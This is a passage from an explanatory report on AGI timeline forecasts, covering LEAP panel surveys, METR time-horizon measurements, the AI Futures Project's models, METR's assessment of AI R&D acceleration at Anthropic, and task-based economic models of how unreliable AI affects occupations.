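Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

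The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). This calculation is rough, because the medians of separate answers do not have to combine this way.

Asking what a panel will agree on can also cause confusion. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a correction to an earlier result about a "rapid" progress scenario. The Institute had presented experts' answers as the probability that the scenario would happen, but the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the state of AI was closest to that scenario. An expert could give that answer while being sure that the scenario would not happen, if they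 expected about a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway. The AGI question is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires a majority, but it still depends on the panel's judgement.

LEAP's standard for AGI is far above weak AGI. It requires AI to perform at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation is hardest for AI. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the 90th percentile is the threshold for Expert, two levels above Emerging, where most weak AGI would be. A system might do most of the work of accountants, programmers and translators as well as an average professional and still fall far short of LEAP's standard. Forecasts of weak AGI in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in the 2050s can therefore both be right, although the LEAP dates are not evidence that weak AGI will arrive in the 2020s.

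A recent poll with a lower standard gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This is probably still a slightly higher standard than weak AGI. About 22% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which adds up to about two thirds by 2031. However, the poll is small and its respondents seem not entirely consistent. 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must think this and also think that AGI exists or is at most five years away.

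### Forecasts that can already be scored

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. But forecasters have also made predictions a year or two ahead, and many of those were too cautious.

In LEAP's April–May survey, panelists predicted the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

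In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
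| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054 | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

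Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most panelists', and so more accurate. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics, if OpenAI's proof stands. The Millennium Prize problems are famous unsolved problems, each with a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve one. According to Sarma and colleagues, LEAP's experts disagreed widely in 2025, with a quarter of them giving an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter giving only 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end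 of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected the result. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated progress on tests as if scores rose by a constant amount. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and another two doublings would take it to 16%, whereas adding two points each time would take it only to 8%. (Doubling obviously can't continue as a score approaches 100%.)

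### How much Todd's scoring proves

Todd has a stake in the finding that almost everyone was too cautious, because it supports his earlier argument. In a March 2025 article, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. However, he and the other panelists recorded their LEAP forecasts in advance, he reports his own failures, and he says that his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

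A larger problem is that the forecasts are not independent. If AI progressed faster than people expected, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue would all be too low for the same reason, so half a dozen such errors may be little more evidence than one. Test scores also tend to overstate what models can do. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions can leak into training data. Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers are choosing to pay for the models.

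Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. So far, forecasters seem to have predicted the first too late and the last at roughly the right time. This suggests that an earlier forecast for weak AGI doesn't by itself justify an earlier one for its effect on jobs.

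Correcting the LEAP dates by a fixed number of years would also be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, and the errors may not either. The forecasts that failed most badly were about mathematics and programming, where AI is strongest, but LEAP's definition of AGI depends on the occupations where it is weakest. Superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2025. In the 2026 survey they expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast, so Todd's ranking may already be out of date.

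### Predictions by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a good deal harsher on company leaders than Todd is. The site grades prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had marked these three as missed:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
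- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site names no author, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and had settled only five predictions, so the predictions' success rate of one in five means very little. It also deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than the rest.

The verdicts may be compatible with Todd's view. The site marks a prediction as missed if the date passes, while Todd cares how late it comes true. Amodei's prediction could miss its date and still look quite good by Todd's standard if it comes true soon afterwards. Altman's is hard to grade without deciding how much work an agent must do before it has "joined the workforce". Musk's is the clearest failure, because he predicted AI smarter than any human, which is close to superintelligence and far beyond weak AGI.

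The oldest failed forecast on the list dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger counts Hinton's statement as a miss because the workforce grew. That growth shows that his advice about training was bad, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about how well the software could read scans.

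## Extrapolated trends and models of AI progress

Some forecasters measure how fast AI has improved and extend the trend, instead of asking people for dates. The best-known of them work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In November 2026 they moved their forecast for AI that can take over AI research to 2027. That change depends heavily on a study of one company, and most of the evidence behind it isn't public.

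### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, not the model. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then runs models on the same tasks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of early 2025 nearly always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

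METR fits a logistic curve through each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that the model completes a task is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

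A model's time horizon at 50% success can be much longer than its horizon at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR's range for the 50% figure extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives rounded 50% horizons for a series of leading models:

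| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR then evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. The rounded figures above give 7.5 doublings in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or one every 4.7 months. The horizon doubled twice in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Estimates from a short recent period are more relevant if the trend has changed, but one unusually good model can distort them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*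 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a median of 5.5 months for the current doubling time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

The newest models are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most office work, they are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check.

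### From 16 hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If Mythos had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, the number of doublings it takes to get to a month is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

Its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, so the same calculation gives log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75 doublings.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
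|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Three of these four dates fall before the end of 2028, and all four fall before 2030. A system that could complete 80% of month-long tasks would be much more capable than the Metaculus question on weak AGI requires.

However, the calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, although it has changed before. It also starts from a single model that was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models, which makes the dates a little early. The dates for 50% success could instead be too late, because 16 hours is a minimum. If the true figure was 32 hours, they would be one doubling time earlier. The starting figure for 80% success makes less difference. One later account gives Mythos 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring the date based on a four-month doubling time forward by only about six weeks.

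The biggest assumption is that month-long tasks resemble long versions of METR's tasks. A month of real work usually involves unclear instructions, other people and results that nobody can check automatically. A model could have a 50% time horizon of a month on tidy programming tasks and still fail at most month-long projects in an office.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes a simulation that tries to account for AI speeding up its own development, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

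1. **Effective compute.** The model combines the computing power that goes into training an AI system with the efficiency of the training methods. If a company learns to get the same result from half the computing power, its effective compute doubles without any new chips.
2. **Coding automation.** More effective compute produces AI that does more of the programming. The milestone here is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
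3. **Research judgement.** Programmers can build any experiment, but someone has to choose which ones are worth running. The AI Futures authors call this skill "research taste". Once AI has enough of it, the simulation reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.
4. **Feedback.** Automated research improves training methods, which raises effective compute, which in turn makes the AI better at research. This is recursive self-improvement. Whether it speeds up or fizzles out depends on whether the AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

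The last milestone in this section is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is far beyond weak AGI and close to superintelligence.

The least certain part is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. This was first estimated from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. One year of work is about 2,000 hours. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours and doubling every four months, a model would get there in spring 2029. Kokotajlo's date was mid-2028, so his forecast partly depends on the doubling time getting shorter.

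By August the group had added two other ways of setting the requirement, revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the second of these and explain it with a simple formula:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1), and t is the number of months from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates imply an Automated Coder in May 2028, because the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

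The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound, from a METR experiment that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, an internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. Using 1.04 in the formula moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

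Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be weaker evidence for those dates if the same recent surge in coding tools raised revenue, uplift and time horizons.

### How the forecasts moved

The project became famous for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, although he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

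| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The final row shows a bigger change than it seems to, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

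Forecasts for an Automated Coder had wide ranges. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029 with a similarly long tail, extending to 2050.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also grade *AI 2027* against events. In April they said that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August they estimated 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo's team had itself put the speed-up that AI gives its developers, which drives the scenario, at only 17% of the prediction. Kokotajlo's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. This is a fair point about demand, but it doesn't answer the objection about research, which METR's study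 of Anthropic does address.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Four METR researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, including results from unreleased models. They published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

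The project's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

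They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told them that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make the key contributions on its own.

The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 by analysing the data in other reasonable ways, and only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress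 before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would make 1.9 too low.

Anthropic's own figures on automation are more dramatic and harder to interpret. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. Its earlier essay *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, the increase still implies that researchers got more than twice as much done, though others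 at METR disagree.

Anthropic's staff also estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not translate into the same gain for the company. A separate METR survey (2026) gives further reason for doubt. Technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they know about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

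### From a doubled pace to 2027

The AI Futures Project treated METR's report as its most important new evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A rough calculation gives the same result. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which brings the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

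Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires each researcher's productivity to rise by much more than that, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because people work faster. AI Futures calculates that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on the measure where the scenario had looked worst.

They then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

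| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

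The full model's date moves later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

These methods are less independent than they appear. Most use data from Anthropic, so if its staff and its benchmark scores exaggerate progress, several of the dates will be too early. The last method also assumes that METR's estimate is not too high, because it keeps only the simulations that match it. Yet less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. That mismatch could mean either that the model was too slow or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues say that their analysis of what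 went wrong with the model is highly preliminary.

### The case against 2027

Outsiders cannot check METR's report because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the removal. He said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to go public.

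METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the report's authors was offered a job at Anthropic during the project and declined. METR would now require someone in that position to withdraw. Its findings were not especially favorable to Anthropic. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was worded less confidently, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but concludes that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's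 early-warning threshold.

Evidence from OpenAI is a more serious challenge to METR's estimate. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published more detailed data on its own research about a week after METR's report and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. If AI speeds up research as much as METR's estimate implies, it is odd that a competitor with comparable models gained so little, though Anthropic may have automated more of its research than OpenAI.

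In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at real research tasks instead of benchmarks. Data from inside two companies suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

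A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. People who already know a project can also work up to ten times faster on it than the skilled outsiders METR measures, so a large part of the gap is to be expected. Naam's stronger point is that between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

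Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's conclusions and then changed his mind. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Anthropic would have good reason to buy more computing power for experiments if its researchers became more productive. In one model he uses, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. That would explain a good part, but not most, of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

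Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps individual researchers as much as they think. In the same model, AI can be the main explanation for METR's result only if it makes each researcher about seven times faster. If that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. He calculates that these answers imply each researcher works only 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

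This comparison leaves out what researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, so 1.3 underestimates AI's total effect. It is a better estimate of the change over the past year, because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, but not by a lot. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration did not happen.

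In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts METR's findings and says they should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. His odds are still lower than the AI Futures Project's. In a later post, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if development continued unrestricted and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

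### Whether missing abilities would hold AI back

Even a correct forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher would not show when AI will surpass experts in other fields. The AI Futures Project expects that to happen soon afterward, because automated researchers could work on whatever abilities AI still lacks, and Mowshowitz agrees. Tadepalli describes the opposing view that AI needs data from outside AI research to become good at other work, and that gathering this data takes time. Software can run thousands of experiments on itself in a day, but the results of a business strategy or a course of medical treatment take longer. METR's report contains no evidence on this question because it covers only progress in AI research and on well-specified tasks.

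The disagreement is about how much an AI can learn about messy work without doing it. Progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence on this question, because a computer can check the answers in both. The uneven abilities of current models give the doubters some support. But some weaknesses have disappeared within a single model generation, and faster research could remove others sooner.

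### How long weak AGI would last

If the AI Futures Project is right, the weak AGI stage could be very short. Its forecasters' estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, while one recent Metaculus median for weak AGI is September 2027. AI could surpass top experts within months of meeting the Metaculus criteria, or even before anyone tests it on the Atari game. Metaculus forecasters expected a much slower step from weak AGI to superintelligence, with a median of almost 33 months.

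If the doubters are right about missing abilities, the weak AGI stage could last for many years. An AI might be better than any human at AI research and still count as weak AGI, because it would be worse than an experienced nurse, lawyer or manager at much of what they do.

METR's measurements suggest a third way to estimate the length, based on how long AI takes to become reliable. For tasks that take a working month, the dates for 50% and 80% success are about 2.4 doublings apart, which is nine or ten months at the faster rate and nearly 17 at the slower one. A model that fails one task in five is far too unreliable for many jobs. If the same curve is extended to 99% success, Mythos has a horizon of only about four minutes. On that curve, a model that completes half of all month-long tasks would need nearly eight more doublings to complete 99% of them, which would take between two and a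 half and four and a half years.

That last estimate is very rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and a few faulty tasks would be enough to make one unreliable. The estimate also doesn't account for any speed-up from automated research. Still, it shows how, for several years, AI could do impressive long projects without being dependable enough to work unsupervised.

All these lengths also depend on what companies and governments choose to do. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The AI Futures forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.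 A pause at that point would deliberately keep AI at roughly the level of weak AGI, and their forecasts for 2027 would no longer apply.

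## Theory: which occupations a general but unreliable system affects first

An AI system that does impressive work but often fails can still change a job, because an employer can hand it some of the work and have someone check the results. Which jobs it changes first depends on how often it succeeds, how long checking takes and what happens when a mistake gets through.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

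Economists usually analyse automation task by task. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced this approach in 2003 to explain how computers had changed work. They divided tasks into routine and non-routine, and into cognitive and manual. Computers replaced people at routine tasks, such as keeping accounts, because programmers could write down the rules. Computers also made people more productive at non-routine cognitive tasks, such as analysing a problem or persuading a client.

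Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built on this idea with a model of the economy in which firms assign each task either to workers or to capital, including software. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) explains that automating a task takes work away from the people who did it but also lowers costs, which can increase demand for the product and so for people who do the remaining tasks. New tasks can also appear, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) analyses these separately from automation. In this model, workers' share of income falls if automation outpaces the creation of new tasks.

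If software starts reconciling a bookkeeper's accounts, she loses that work but has more time to advise clients. More small firms may hire bookkeepers if the service gets cheaper, and checking the software may become a new task. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, use job advertisements to argue that automation increases demand for workers' more detailed skills.

A worker's pay depends partly on which tasks the software takes over. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), wages can rise if technology handles the tasks that need little expertise, because the remaining job is more specialised. If it handles the expert tasks, more people can do the job, and wages can fall even while employment grows.

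The split between routine and non-routine tasks is a poor predictor of which tasks language models can do well. The models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so they can draft a legal letter or a marketing plan, which earlier software could not. They also make mistakes on tasks that older software did perfectly.

### Why automating most of a job may not remove it

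Adding up tasks can mislead when the tasks depend on one another. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to AI.

The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through a simple version. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. A worker with h hours divides them equally, so each task has quality ah/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If the firm automates k tasks at quality θ, the worker spends the freed time on the others, and output becomes

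Y = θᵏ × (ah / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In this model, if a firm automates eight of a job's ten tasks, output rises as long as the AI achieves more than about 67% of the worker's original quality on those eight. The worker is still essential because output falls to zero if nobody does the other two tasks. Each hour of the worker's time may also be worth more than before, so wages can rise.

This version overstates the benefit because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. If two tasks each get five times as much time, each is done five times as well, and total output is 25 times as high if the AI matches the worker's old quality on the other tasks. But few people would become five times better at meeting clients by spending five times as long with them. The worker's remaining tasks still matter, but the gain from concentrating on them is probably much smaller than this version predicts.

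An occupation's "exposure" is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure indices that add up tasks will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. Automation can also come in sudden steps, even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the rest.

aleximas argues that jobs with few tasks are more at risk. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains much more from automating the last remaining task in a job than one of twenty, because it then saves the whole wage. Long-haul truck driving consists mostly of one task, so reliable self-driving trucks could eliminate the job even though it scores low for exposure to language models. A reader of the post points out that office workers could become steadily more valuable until their last few tasks are automated together.

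The effect on employment also depends on demand. If ten workers each become ten times as productive and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one of them. If customers respond by buying more than ten times as much, the firm has to hire more workers.

The O-ring argument gives more reason to expect human tasks to survive than human jobs. If AI does eight of the ten tasks for a whole team, a few people may be able to do the other two for everyone. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, imagine AI bookkeepers that work at 80% of human quality, while one person catches the errors of fifty of them. An employer would then cut its human bookkeepers and keep a small team for exceptions. This hypothetical case works only if one person can check fifty AI bookkeepers.

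### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes, checking an AI's attempt takes 12, and the worker has to redo a failed attempt from scratch. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected human time in minutes is

12 + 60 × (1 − p)

Delegation saves time once the success rate p is above 12/60, or 20%. In general, the break-even success rate is the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, uses the same formula but adds the time the model takes.

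*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the worker keeps asking the AI until it succeeds, which takes 12/p minutes on average.

| AI success rate | Human time if the worker redoes failures | Human time if the worker asks the AI again |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 42 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
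| 100% | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

The break-even point is the same either way. Asking again looks much better at 50%, but only if each attempt has an independent chance of success, and a model may well fail repeatedly at the same task for the same reason.

An AI that fails at half its tasks can therefore be worth using, which is why weak AGI could affect work well before it is dependable. But if checking took 48 minutes, the AI would have to succeed more than 80% of the time. Checking also limits the gain from better AI, since even a perfect system makes the worker only five times as fast in this example if someone still checks everything. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a similar limit of 3.6 times for GPT-5 on GDPval's tasks.

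The example is optimistic, partly because the cases an AI fails may be harder than average, a concern that *The Last Human Gate* (2026) takes from older research on automation. If the failures at a 90% success rate each took a person 120 minutes, the expected time would be 24 minutes instead of 18.

Checkers also miss errors. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task that get through. The result is the longest an error can take to put right before delegation stops saving time. Suppose the checker catches four out of five failures, and the worker makes no errors when working alone. At 90% success, delegation saves about 43 minutes per task and lets through two errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall if an error takes less than 36 hours to put right. At 50% success, the limit is only four hours. A clumsy product description takes far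 less time than either limit to fix, while a wrong drug dose could do harm equivalent to far more than 36 hours of work.

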